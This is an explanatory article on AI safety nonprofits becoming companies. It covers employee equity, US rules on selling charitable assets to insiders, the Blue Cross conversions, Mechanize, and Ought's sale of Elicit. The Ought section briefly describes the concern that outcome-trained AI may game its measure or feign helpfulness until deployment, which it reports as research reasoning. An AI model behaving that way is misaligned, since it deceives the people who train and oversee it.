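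In 2017, OpenAI's founders discussed the idea of a for-profit that would attract investors and give employees a stake, according to Local News Matters. OpenAI's lawyer made the clearest claim that it needed the subsidiary to recruit elite researchers, as reported in Parameter's *Elon Musk claims ownership of OpenAI vision in $150B legal battle*, but the lawyer's job was to argue OpenAI's case.

However, OpenAI recruited at least one of the most sought-after people in the field before it had shares to offer. Ilya Sutskever, its first star scientist, turned down $6 million a year from Google to join the nonprofit, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have recruited hundreds of people this way.

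Musk's lawyers suggested a less flattering motive, personal gain. They showed the jury a line from Brockman's 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman explained that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. His stake is now worth nearly $30 billion. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The trial ended without settling how much each motive mattered. OpenAI needed investors to pay for expensive computers, but the founders were plainly also thinking about shares for staff and for themselves.

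Smaller safety groups have said little about pay. Apollo Research explained its move by citing customer demand, the scale of work it thinks necessary and the large market it expects for AI safety. Luthien wanted to join a startup programme that accepts only for-profits, and thought grants came too slowly for a fast-moving market. Both can now offer staff shares. At least one of them probably considered this, but that is a guess, as neither announcement mentions it.

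### Do shares reward the right people?

Austin Chen of Manifund thinks shares help with hiring but, more importantly, record in numbers how much of a company's success each person owns. Chen argues that credit for a nonprofit's project is a matter of reputation, which works while AI safety is small but won't if the field grows a hundredfold. At that size, he says, people will take on work that doesn't suit them, count the same achievement twice, and negotiate over vague ideas of who was responsible for what.

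He also wants founders to have more leverage over funders. Founders who sell a successful company don't have to convince grantmakers that it succeeded, as nonprofit founders do, and they can fund and advise the next generation of founders. Shares may also attract capable founders who don't fully share the altruistic aims of the people now funding AI safety.

Stewart agrees that companies reward extreme success much better than nonprofits do, and thinks nonprofit funders should try to fix that. He would like to attract those other founders too, though he worries about what they will do when making money conflicts with the mission. But he doubts that people are paid in proportion to what they contribute. Chief executives are paid so much partly because their decisions have large effects and few people can do the job, but also because they influence the boards that set their pay. He expects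 that many senior engineers and leaders at companies such as Nvidia and SpaceX contributed far more than the chief executive for a tiny fraction of the money. He thinks paying people in shares mostly replaces a grantmaker's judgement with that of a board, which has stronger reasons to care about profit than about doing good.

OpenAI is an awkward example for Chen. Sutskever was instrumental in developing the company's technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), but his stake is less than a quarter the size of Brockman's. Sutskever has left the company, which may explain part of the difference. Altman, the chief executive, has no equity, according to Fortune. Equity at OpenAI is therefore a very poor guide to what each of the three contributed.

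Chen's point about funding holds even if shares reward people unfairly. A founder who got rich partly by luck can still pay for a project that Coefficient Giving turned down, and since most AI safety giving comes from that one funder, a few independent donors could make a real difference. Stewart thinks founders' personal wealth would matter little if charitable money became abundant. He says he trusts people for their thinking, character and track record, and that their income is close to irrelevant. That seems right for choosing whom to listen to, but rich founders can fund projects whether or not he trusts them.

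### The cost to candour, and some partial remedies

Staff who own shares have a personal reason to want the company to grow. At $16 a share, the engineer in the example has a paper gain of $550,000. If delaying a product for safety tests cut the share price by 20 percent, that gain would fall by 29 percent, to $390,000, because the strike price stays at $5. Nonprofit employees can lose their jobs by annoying a funder, but their pay doesn't depend on a share price.

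Resigning in protest can be expensive too. Startup options often expire about three months after an employee leaves. In that time, the engineer would have to find $250,000, and possibly more for tax, to buy shares that might never sell, or lose the gain. Someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can easily afford to quit. The pressure to stay quiet is therefore probably greatest while the shares look valuable but nobody can sell them.

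Shares also give outsiders a reason to discount what staff say. Under questioning by Musk's lawyers at the trial, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). This doesn't show that he slanted his testimony, but outsiders may doubt it, just as they may doubt the motives of the employees who backed Altman against the board in November 2023, when a staff share sale was pending. Such doubts could be a serious handicap for a group that sells its opinion of whether an AI system is safe.

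OpenAI tried several safeguards in 2019. Employees and investors signed agreements that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The company also capped what employees could make from their shares, with higher caps for those who joined earlier, according to *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2024), a transcript from STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship programme. But a cap barely weakens the appeal of growth until the shares' value approaches it, and OpenAI replaced its capped shares with ordinary ones in 2025.

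In June 2015, Altman proposed giving researchers shares in Y Combinator's startups, so that they would have a large financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build". Musk objected that combining that stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". His objection was reasonable, since staff would earn nothing extra if their own work succeeded. But they could also slow that work down without losing money, which may matter more for a safety group. Few nonprofits could copy the plan, because most have no shares in other companies to give away.

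Staff can also pledge to donate some of their gains. If the engineer promised 80 percent of the $2.95 million, the private gain would shrink to $590,000. That reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, because someone who plans to give the money to a good cause may want the shares to rise even more. A pledge to donate later also leaves the shares with the employee until then. Brockman had made no such gift by the time of the trial, where one of Musk's lawyers asked why he hadn't given the bulk of his fortune to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

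Nonprofits can reward people without issuing shares by paying them more, as METR does. They can also give successful people a budget for grants to others, a practice called regranting. Chen says Manifund runs its regranting programme partly to reward people in this way. He would like people such as Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, to have money for promising projects that don't fit their own organizations. Stewart supports this in principle but says regrantors often fail to spend the money. He guesses that regranting well takes at least a day a week, and a successful founder may have better uses for that time. A grant budget also doesn't improve the recipient's own finances. One researcher OpenAI was trying to recruit in 2016 said money wasn't his main concern, but he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area.

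Chen would like large funders to award prizes for specific good work after it is done, much as governments have promised to buy vaccines that don't exist yet. He would combine this with for-profit companies, which early investors would fund in the hope of a prize. If a $10 million prize were paid out to shareholders, the engineer with options on 0.32 percent of the company would receive at most $32,000, minus the cost of exercising them. Options with an exercise price based on a $50 million valuation would therefore be worthless unless much larger prizes followed. A nonprofit could win the same prize but could pass it on to staff only as reasonable pay. Either way, the funder would have to decide what the work was worth, which Chen admits would take teams of skilled grantmakers.

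## The legal rules for moving charitable assets into a company

Researchers at a charity can resign and start a company, but they can't simply take the charity's property. US tax law requires donated money and assets to stay in the charitable sector (Fortune, 2024). A company that wants these assets generally has to pay fair market value, which is what a willing and well-informed buyer would pay a willing seller. That price is hard to set fairly because the buyers often run the charity.

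### A transfer step by step

Suppose a US charity has $500,000 in the bank and has written a program that detects deception in AI models. Its two founders, who sit on its five-member board, want to start a company based on the program.

The charity first lists what it owns: code, data, its name, contracts with customers and unspent grants. Code that employees wrote normally belongs to the charity, but contractors and volunteers may own what they wrote unless they signed it over, and a sponsored project's code usually belongs to the fiscal sponsor. If the charity has released the code under an open-source licence, the company can usually use it without buying anything, and would be paying mostly for the name, the data and any unpublished work.

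The founders then leave the decision to the other three directors. The founders can explain the plan and answer questions, but they shouldn't vote or negotiate for the charity. A director who expects a job or shares in the company has the same conflict of interest, and if that rules out all three, the charity needs new directors. The independent directors should have their own lawyer and valuer. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Rose Chan Loui said that OpenAI's nonprofit had separate lawyers in 2024, but she didn't know whether it had its own valuation experts.

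Once an outside valuer has estimated the price, the charity and the company agree on how the company will pay. It can pay in cash or shares, or take a licence, under which the charity keeps the code and the company pays to use it.

State attorneys general oversee charities, and some states require a charity to tell the attorney general about a large sale. In California, a charity must give 20 days' written notice before disposing of all or substantially all of its assets, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5913*. The California Attorney General's *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* defines "substantially all" as 75 percent, by either book value or market value. If the program's market value is $2 million, it makes up 80 percent of the example charity's assets, so the charity has to give notice even if its accounts value the program at nothing. It can't avoid giving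 notice by selling the program in pieces. Because insiders stand to gain, the notice must also give the price, the estimated market value, the benefit to the charity and any alternatives the board considered.

California requires notice of such a sale but doesn't require permission. Because the founders are directors, the charity can ask the attorney general to approve the deal, which protects it from later lawsuits over self-dealing. The attorney general's office tries to answer within 60 days. New York is stricter. Public.Law's *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 511* requires a court to find that the terms are fair and reasonable and that the sale promotes the charity's purposes. Public.Law's *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 511-A* allows the attorney general to authorize the sale instead, set its terms and direct where the money goes.

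The charity has to handle restricted grants separately, because the funder gave the money for a particular project. The charity can finish the project itself, ask the funder to let the company take it over, or return the money. If a private foundation agrees to fund the company instead, it has to check that the company spends the grant on the charitable purpose.

After the sale, the charity has to use the proceeds for its own purpose or, if it closes, pass them to another charity. Founders who stay on its board need to keep out of decisions about grants to their company, because otherwise they could buy the program at a fair price and then vote to grant the money back to the company.

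### When insiders pay too little

The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) describes two overlapping prohibitions. The statute prohibits all private inurement, which occurs when a charity's earnings or assets enrich an insider (someone with control or influence over the charity). For example, courts found private inurement when a psychiatric hospital's board members bought the hospital for significantly less than it was worth. Private benefit also includes gains to outsiders, such as investors, but the IRS allows it if it is incidental compared with the benefit to the public.

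A charity that breaks either rule can lose its tax exemption, but that penalty harms the charity and lets the insiders keep what they gained. In 1996 Congress added section 4958 to the tax code, which taxes the insiders. It applies to "excess benefit transactions", in which a public charity gives a "disqualified person" more than it gets in return. Disqualified persons include anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, their close family members, and companies in which these people hold more than 35 percent of the votes. Founders therefore can't avoid the tax by resigning shortly before the sale or by buying the assets through a new company they control.

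If the founders pay $500,000 for the $2 million program, the excess benefit is $1.5 million. The penalties, at the rates in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*, are as follows.

| Penalty or repayment | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 25 percent of the excess benefit | Founders | $375,000 |
| Correction of the underpayment | Founders | $1.5 million plus interest |
| Tax of 200 percent if they don't correct it in time | Founders | $3 million |
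| Tax of 10 percent on managers who knowingly and wilfully took part | Approving directors | $20,000, because of a cap |

If the founders correct the deal, they pay a total of $2.375 million, plus interest, for a program worth $2 million. If they don't, the taxes alone come to $3.375 million. The directors who approved the deal risk far less. Their tax would be $150,000 without the cap, and they owe nothing if they relied on a valuer's reasoned written opinion.

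The founders' best protection is the procedure that charities use to approve executive pay, which also applies to sales of property. If the independent directors approve the sale in advance, rely on comparable data and promptly record their decision, the IRS presumes that the price was fair. The record should show who was present for the debate and vote, and what any conflicted directors did. The IRS can overcome the presumption only with strong enough evidence against the data the directors used.

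A private foundation usually can't sell assets to its insiders, even at full price. A different section of the tax code treats such a sale as self-dealing and taxes the whole amount rather than the discount. On a $2 million sale at a fair price, the insiders would owe at least $200,000 and would have to undo the deal.

### Pricing software that has never earned anything

These penalties depend on a valuation that may be little more than an educated guess. *Caracci v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2006), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, describes the three methods valuers generally use. The income approach estimates what the owner will earn from the property, the cost approach estimates the cost of replacing it, and the market approach uses the prices of similar sales.

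None of these methods works well for early research software. Suppose the charity spent $3 million developing its program, but a competitor who had read the published papers could rebuild it for $600,000. The program has no revenue, and the founders' plan to sell $10 million worth a year may fail. There may be no recorded sale of a similar program. An honest valuer could defend a price of a few hundred thousand dollars or several million. The program may also be worth less to anyone who can't hire the founders, which gives the founders a strong bargaining position.

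In *Caracci*, valuations of the same business differed by even more. In 1995, a Mississippi family that ran Sta-Home, a group of nonprofit home-nursing agencies, moved the agencies' assets into companies the family owned, which took on the agencies' debts in return. The IRS put the family's excess benefit at $18.5 million, and the Tax Court put it at about $5 million. In 2006, the appeals court found no excess benefit.

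The family had obtained two appraisals when they made the change. Their expert later studied the business for eight weeks, while the government's expert spent only two days in Mississippi. Good records evidently help, but the family still waited 11 years for a final answer.

This result offers only limited reassurance to founders of an AI company. The court accepted that Sta-Home, which had lost money for years, was worth less than its debts. Sta-Home had little hope of ever making a profit, because nearly all its income came from government health programmes that paid no more than its costs. An AI startup can lose money every year and still be valuable, because investors will pay for a small chance of a very large profit. If founders are negotiating a seed round while they buy the charity's software, the investors' offer is evidence of the software's value, although part of the offer is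 for the team.

A quick resale can also make the original price look far too low. In 1984, three officials of a nonprofit health plan in Pennsylvania bought the plan for $100,000 and sold it two years later for $20 million, according to Garigan (2004), in *Health Conversion Foundations*. The original contract could have given charity a share of the proceeds from any resale within, say, five years. An AI safety nonprofit that is unsure what its assets are worth could ask for the same term.

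### Cash now or shares later

Apollo's nonprofit took cash and Ought took shares. To compare the two, suppose the charity can have either $2 million in cash or 20 percent of the new company, and all shares have equal rights. If investors later buy 20 percent of the company in each of two rounds, the charity's stake falls to 12.8 percent.

| Outcome | Chance | All cash | All shares | Half of each |
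|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company fails | 80% | $2 million | $0 | $1 million |
| It sells for $30 million | 19% | $2 million | $3.84 million | $2.92 million |
| It sells for $1 billion | 1% | $2 million | $128 million | $65 million |

With these made-up chances, all three choices are worth about $2 million on average. But the charity gets nothing from the shares in four cases out of five, and most of their average value comes from the one case in a hundred. A charity that still has staff to pay probably needs at least some cash, while one that plans to wind down and leave its money to others can take more risk. Even then, the large payout might come only after many years. By that time, donors who own AI shares may also be rich, so an extra $128 million would matter less.

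Chan Loui suggested that OpenAI's nonprofit receive a mixture of cash and equity, which would give it money to spend immediately and a share of any later success. Another compromise is for a charity to license its code to the company for perhaps 5 percent of sales. The charity would keep the code if the company failed, but investors may refuse to back a company that doesn't own its main product.

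### Extra rules for a subsidiary

A charity with a subsidiary has to treat it as a separate business. The subsidiary needs its own accounts, contracts and managers, and the two organizations should pay each other a fair price for shared staff or offices. The charity can appoint the subsidiary's board and set broad policy. But if it runs the subsidiary day to day, the IRS may treat the subsidiary's business as the charity's own and question the charity's tax exemption. A charity that wants control for safety reasons therefore has to exercise most of it through the board.

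Under the excess benefit rules, the IRS also counts benefits from every entity a charity controls, so founders can't avoid the tax by buying underpriced shares in the subsidiary instead of underpriced software from the charity. If the charity later gives up control of the subsidiary, it should be paid for that too. Chan Loui had heard of buyers paying as much as 40 percent extra for a controlling stake.

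A charity can run a business itself, but it pays tax on income from any business it runs regularly that isn't substantially related to its purpose. The federal rate is 21 percent, so the tax on a $1 million profit from unrelated software sales would be $210,000. Testing AI models for dangerous behaviour would probably count as related work for a safety charity, while selling a general chatbot probably wouldn't. Chan Loui thinks the launch of ChatGPT probably showed that OpenAI's work had become commercial. Too much unrelated business can also endanger the charity's tax exemption, but there is no fixed limit.

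A subsidiary that is an ordinary corporation pays the same 21 percent on its profits, and the charity receives dividends tax-free. The charity usually owes tax on interest, rent and royalties from a subsidiary it controls, because the subsidiary deducts them from its own profits. So the subsidiary saves little or no tax, but it keeps commercial work from threatening the charity's tax exemption, shields the charity from the subsidiary's debts and can sell shares.

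Private foundations also have to stay under the 20 percent limit on a company's voting stock, which counts shares held by the foundation's managers, major donors and their families. If a foundation holds 10 percent of a company and its directors hold 15 percent, the total is 5 points over the limit. The foundation owes a tax of 10 percent a year on the value of the excess, and 200 percent if it doesn't sell the excess in time. If the directors own more than 20 percent, the foundation can keep almost no stock. A public charity can become a private foundation if it gets most of its income from one donor or from dividends from its own company, so a successful subsidiary could subject its parent to these limits.

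The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales. Trustees normally can't buy property from their own charity unless its governing document, the Commission or a court allows it. UK charities also use trading subsidiaries, but with a tax advantage. The subsidiary can donate its whole profit to the charity and deduct the gift, so it may pay no corporation tax. This works best when the charity owns the whole company, because outside shareholders will want some of the profit. UK law has no equivalent of the American 20 percent limit.

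### The health insurers of the 1990s

The closest precedent for large transfers comes from American health insurance. Many Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans began as charities in the 1930s and later had to compete with commercial insurers for customers and capital. In 1994 their national association began to let for-profit companies own them, and many became for-profit companies or sold themselves.

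Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets to a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. State regulators initially approved the move without requiring any payment to charity, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets of Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2004). They then decided they had failed to protect the charity's assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million, but Gary Mendoza, the state's Commissioner of Corporations, refused it. Regulators required the nonprofit to dedicate its 80 percent stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). Blue Cross eventually gave up $3.2 billion in cash and shares.

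The money went to two new foundations, both of which still exist. The California Endowment initially received $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation $2.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. WellPoint's share price tripled after the conversion, so paying the charity in full evidently didn't ruin the company.

Mendoza was relying on the doctrine of cy pres (Norman French for "as near as possible"), which requires a charity's assets to go to a purpose close to the original one when the charity changes its function or tax status. But Governing's *Stinging the Blues* credits much of his success to Blue Cross's political mistakes, such as insulting a leading legislator. Other states applied similar principles and got very different results.

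| State | What the plan or its buyer paid | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| California | $3.2 billion | Two health foundations |
| Missouri (St. Louis plan) | Shares later worth about $400 million, after a lawsuit | A health foundation |
| Wisconsin | $250 million | Two medical schools |
| Virginia | $175 million | The state's general fund |
| Colorado | $155 million | A health foundation |
| Nevada | $1.5 million | A children's health foundation |

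The plans differed in size, so the sums alone don't show which state got a fair price. But Nevada never valued its plan before a merger moved the assets to Colorado. Even a fair price doesn't help the original cause if the government takes the money. Virginia spent the money from its plan on debt relief. New York State kept the assets of its Empire plan, partly to repay political obligations, according to *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross*.

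Colorado used competing bids to find a price for a nonprofit health plan. The insurer Anthem raised its offer from $100 million to $155 million after others showed interest, and a former insurance commissioner thought bidding was a better test of value than hearings. But Anthem had already negotiated fees that the plan would owe if it sold to someone else. WellPoint withdrew a $266 million offer when the plan wouldn't say whether those fees would apply. A safety nonprofit could also invite bids, though it might reasonably refuse to sell a test for dangerous models to a company whose models it tests.

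The conversion of Health Net, another California insurer, is the best argument for taking shares. Health Net valued itself at $104 million in 1991, but campaigners persuaded regulators to demand $300 million plus 80 percent of the new company's stock, according to Garigan. Thirty-three executives bought the other 20 percent for $1.5 million, and four years later their shares were worth more than $300 million. They paid so little because the company owed the foundation much of its price as debt. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* compared the deal to a leveraged buyout, in which buyers acquire a company mostly with borrowed money. The foundation's proceeds grew from about $350 million to more than $1 billion after later mergers, according to Grantmakers In Health, and it would have missed most of that growth if it had accepted only cash.

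Garigan reports that by May 2003, conversions of insurers, hospitals and other health organizations had created more than 165 foundations with about $16.4 billion in total. Chan Loui says her colleague Jill Horwitz, an expert on these conversions, thinks a couple of the large foundations should have received much more.

Critics of OpenAI cited Blue Cross when they asked for OpenAI's assets to go to an independent nonprofit, according to LAist. The attorneys general instead accepted a deal that left OpenAI's own nonprofit with shares in the company. Small safety groups are less likely to attract this much attention. Mendoza spent most of his three years in office on Blue Cross, and no official will do that for a $2 million program. If the founders want to buy the program cheaply, the charity's independent directors may be the only people able to stop them.

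### Know-how and the case of Mechanize

A charity can own code and data and require staff to keep its secrets, but it doesn't own its researchers' skill or judgement, so even careful directors can't sell them. California, where many AI researchers work, also doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor. A team can therefore resign and write a new program without owing the charity anything, as long as it doesn't copy protected code or use confidential information.

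In 2025 three people from Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that provides training data to help AI replace human workers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Chris Leong called this "a massive burning of the commons". He argued that forecasting groups need staff with varied views, and that others need to be able to share information with those staff without worrying that they will use it to speed up AI for profit. He thought the episode damaged trust and weakened the case for funding Epoch, but he did not accuse the founders of taking Epoch's property. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $9 million because of concern that AI might kill everyone.

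Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, defended the company when Leong later criticized its plan to automate software engineering. He thought this was unlikely to set off a runaway acceleration in AI, and said that even if it did, he wouldn't expect the company's work to be harmful on balance. He argued that faster AI would bring better medicine, new technology and economic gains to people alive today sooner, and he saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh these benefits. Some commenters suspected that the chance to make money had influenced the founders' thinking, though one of them admitted they had no way of knowing.

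Barnett's defence is a reason to think Mechanize might do good, but it doesn't address Leong's complaint about trust. Donors who paid for Epoch's work because they feared rapid AI progress could feel used even if Barnett turned out to be right. But another commenter argued that Epoch can't hire people who disagree about AI and also guarantee that none of them will start a company its donors dislike. Leong replied that he hadn't suggested hiring only people who expect advanced AI soon. He wanted groups to be more careful about whom they empower, which is sensible but hard to turn into a hiring rule.

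Leong also predicted that Epoch would probably find it harder to raise money. There has been little sign of that, given the size of the grants Epoch has received since.

A charity has a stronger claim to work that people do before they leave. Employment contracts commonly give the employer ownership of any related software that staff write while employed. If founders start on their company's product before resigning, the charity may therefore already own that work, and the founders would have to buy it at a fair price.

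## Ought and Elicit: selling the research to a new company

In 2023, most of Ought's staff left the charity for a new company, taking their main project, Elicit, with them. Ought received shares in the company in return. Elicit searches for scientific papers and extracts information from them. Ought had built it partly to test an idea about making AI safer, so the sale is an early example of safety research moving from donor funding to investor funding.

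### Checking the steps instead of the result

Ought was formed in 2016 and led by Andreas Stuhlmüller. It wanted AI to help with questions such as whether to have a medical procedure. Machine learning works best with a clear measure of success, which many important questions lack. Ought therefore studied factored cognition, splitting a hard question into pieces so small that people can answer or check each one without knowing the whole problem.

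In an August 2022 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought gave the example of checking whether a study was double-blind, meaning neither participants nor researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. The first step is to ask about participants and researchers separately. The question about participants leads to whether there was a placebo, then to which paragraphs discuss placebos, and finally to whether a given paragraph states that there was a placebo. A small AI model can answer that last question and point to the relevant phrases, and a person can check the answer in seconds.

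Ought called this supervising the process. The usual alternative is to supervise outcomes, by training a system as a whole to produce results that score well. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) compares the two using an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns to recommend the trades, product launches and hires that later bring high returns. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that a human supervisor has examined closely, with the help of AI tools, and judged in advance to be good. A mixed version might imitate human decisions but let an opaque model choose between several that look equally good.

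Ought had a short-term and a long-term reason to prefer process to outcomes. The short-term reason was that some of the most important work has no outcomes to train on. Nobody can wait 30 years to find out whether a forecast was right, but a person can check the reasoning behind it today. The long-term reason was that a powerful system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure. If human ratings are the measure, for example, training can't distinguish a helpful system from one that pretends to be helpful until it is deployed.

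One forum user worried that the small models might have harmful goals, or that a large collection of them might pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Ought replied that a small model would be less able to hide a scheme, and that a narrow task is easier to test. It also admitted that it couldn't completely avoid training whole systems on results, and hoped only to do less of it. A reader on LessWrong, where Ought also published the argument, thought people's limited time for supervision might be better spent specifying the desired outcome more precisely.

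If a system made of checkable steps gives worse answers than one trained as a whole, most companies will choose the second. Ought therefore wanted to prove with Elicit that the safer method could compete, so that others would adopt it out of self-interest.

The early evidence was mixed. Ought tested factored cognition with people before language models were good enough to do much of the work. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on its experiments. In one experiment, Ought wrote short arguments, some valid and some not, for claims about film reviews. It showed each participant a single step without the review or the other steps. The participants caught some invalid arguments by spotting implausible steps. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was still brittle even for arguments of one to five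 steps.

Brittleness matters more as arguments get longer. If people judge each step correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will judge every step of a five-step argument correctly only 59 percent of the time, and every step of a 20-step argument only 12 percent of the time. A practical system would need much more reliable judgements or a way to catch mistakes, such as having several people check each step.

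### Why a safety group built a product

Donors paid for these experiments. In one early round, Ought raised $3.8 million, including about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $900,000 from Paul Christiano, $150,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $100,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Christiano, an alignment researcher, sat on Ought's board, and much of its approach is based on his ideas. Over the five years to February 2023, Ought received $13.1 million in gifts, according to Siviq's *Ought Inc*, a summary of its tax returns.

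By the time of the question-and-answer session, Ought had ten people and described itself as an applied AI lab with a product-driven approach to alignment. About 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and roughly 10,000 used it each month. One forum user asked why Ought didn't work on alignment directly.

Ought turned to a product partly because its experiments had been hard to interpret. It had struggled to decide whether to test factored cognition on essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When a test failed, it couldn't tell whether the method was wrong or the task was badly chosen. A product with real users supplied the tasks. For instance, researchers often need to know how strong a study's evidence is, and that question divides naturally into smaller ones.

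Ought also needed people who cared about careful reasoning, because its method depends on human judgement of each step. The researchers using Elicit cared about careful reasoning and could mark wrong answers as they found them. The team also liked building things, and thought somebody would eventually have to turn alignment theory into practice, especially if advanced AI came soon.

Ought thought that its own research happened to fit a product unusually well, and that different teams should try different approaches. It said it probably wouldn't be building a product if it were working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows. An ELK researcher might spend a year on a mathematical counterexample that no customer would pay for.

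Even so, an impressive research result might be useless to customers, and the most useful feature might teach Ought nothing about alignment. Using a bigger model might sometimes be the best way to improve the product, but it wouldn't test factored cognition. Thirteen months before announcing the sale to a for-profit, Ought thought the combination had worked well so far, but expected to have "a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit".

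In 2022 Ought was asking individual users for donations and thought it might later launch more commercial products, such as a service for organizations that wanted to run Elicit on their own documents. It said it would have to balance financial sustainability against keeping Elicit widely accessible. Elicit was already expensive to run. For the year to February 2023, Siviq lists Ought as spending $1.1 million on information technology, more than a third of its total spending, and earning only $4,000 from its services.

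Donations that year were $5.0 million, up from less than $0.8 million the year before. Ought ended the year with $5.7 million, enough for about 22 months at its current spending. Ought could evidently still raise money from donors, but a company serving hundreds of thousands of people would find it hard to plan around gifts that vary this much.

### How Ought sold Elicit

In September 2023, Ought announced the sale of its intellectual property to Elicit, by then an independent PBC. Directors Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision. According to Ought, none of the three had a conflict of interest in the new company. They had advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation of the intellectual property.

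Ought's directors gave two reasons for the sale. They thought that letting Elicit raise money and grow was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, and that the shares Ought received were valuable enough to make the sale a prudent financial decision on its own. They also thought it might be important to keep AI's ability to help people reason as advanced as possible at every stage of AI progress. On this view, a successful Elicit would contribute to safety even if it published no alignment research.

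Changes to the board and management suggest that Ought prepared for the sale over several months. Cotton-Barratt joined the board in May 2023, and Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as chief executive in August, according to *Ought Inc*, ProPublica's collection of its tax data. Stuhlmüller went on to run Elicit. Evans and Christiano had already been on the board for more than five years, so they did not join just to approve the sale.

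The board looks less independent because Ought named Stuhlmüller as its sole member in its return for the year to February 2023. A member of a nonprofit has votes but no claim on its money. Only he could elect directors, and he had a vote on any sale of substantially all the charity's assets, as Siviq shows. He may have given up these powers before September. If he hadn't, the future head of the buyer could choose the seller's directors, and the sale may have needed his approval as well as theirs. That would make the outside valuation more important, though it wouldn't make the price unfair.

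Ought's announcement doesn't give the valuation or the percentage of Elicit that the charity received, so outsiders can't check the price. The charity's accounts are little help, because they list its intangible assets at $9,922 in February 2023, clearly less than investors thought Elicit was worth seven months later.

The $9 million seed round equaled more than two-thirds of the gifts Ought had received in five years. Fifty Years, a seed fund for deep tech (companies built on new science or engineering), led the round, and Basis Set, Illusian, Mythos and Julian also invested. Elicit named several individual investors too, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, GitHub co-founder Tom Preston-Werner, Dropbox co-founder Arash Ferdowsi and former Novartis chief executive Thomas Ebeling. Some of the individuals knew about AI alignment, but people from software and pharmaceuticals had obvious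 commercial reasons to be interested.

### Elicit as a company

In February 2025 Elicit raised a Series A of $22 million at a $100 million valuation. Elicit says Spark Capital and Footwork led the round, and Fifty Years, Basis Set and Mythos invested again. Elicit's two rounds raised $31 million in about a year and a half, roughly twice what Ought had received in gifts from its founding to February 2024.

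The Series A investors bought 22 percent of the company if the $100 million includes the new money, or about 18 percent if it doesn't. Either way, Ought's percentage would have fallen by about a fifth unless it bought more shares.

Elicit reported more than 200,000 monthly users at the time of the sale and more than 400,000 in February 2025. Its users in 2023 included people at universities and companies such as Genentech, Novartis and OpenAI. In 2025 it also named as users MicroGenDX, which uses Elicit to find and analyse studies in its field, and VDI/VDE, a consultancy that advises governments and businesses.

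The product has grown well beyond the paper search of 2022. It now searches more than 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trial records, and the more expensive plans include AI agents that carry out research tasks. There is still a free version, and paid plans start at $12 a month, with a professional plan at $49 and a team plan at $79 per person. About 22,000 subscribers at $12 a month would cover what Ought spent in its last full year before the sale. That is 5 to 6 percent of Elicit's monthly users in early 2025, though Elicit surely costs much more to run as a larger company with AI agents.

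With the Series A money, Elicit planned to expand from supporting academic research to supporting decisions by organizations in many industries. Ought had similar plans when it was a charity, so this may not be mission drift. In 2022, it wanted to go from literature reviews to general reasoning, and mentioned journalism, think tanks and policy work as possible uses. Elicit also still says it aims to increase good reasoning, and it presented the Series A as preparation for a period in which AI could transform the economy.

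In 2022 Ought presented Elicit as a way to develop and test a safer kind of AI. When Elicit announced its seed round, it mentioned alignment only as something its investors knew about. Its Series A announcement didn't mention alignment, and neither announcement mentioned process supervision. Companies write funding announcements mainly for customers and future investors, so these omissions are weak evidence about what Elicit's engineers do. In 2025 Elicit promised to bring the transparency of its literature reviews to other decisions, which is at least consistent with the old approach.

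A transparent product doesn't show whether process supervision makes AI safer, because a user can click through to the paper behind an answer even if Elicit trained the underlying model entirely on outcomes. To find out, somebody has to run experiments comparing process supervision with training on outcomes, and publish the results, including the disappointing ones. Ought did some of this with its film-review arguments. A company has less reason than a nonprofit to publish evidence that the method behind its product is brittle.

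### What is left of Ought

Ought's directors expected it to do very little for the next few years, and its spending suggests that it has done very little. The figures below come from ProPublica, except those for 2025, which come from Siviq.

| Year to the end of February | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.75 million | $1.18 million | $3.84 million |
| 2021 | $1.78 million | $1.17 million | $4.43 million |
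| 2022 | $0.80 million | $1.56 million | $3.77 million |
| 2023 | $5.06 million | $3.12 million | $5.71 million |
| 2024 (year of the sale) | $2.16 million | $2.41 million | $1.96 million |
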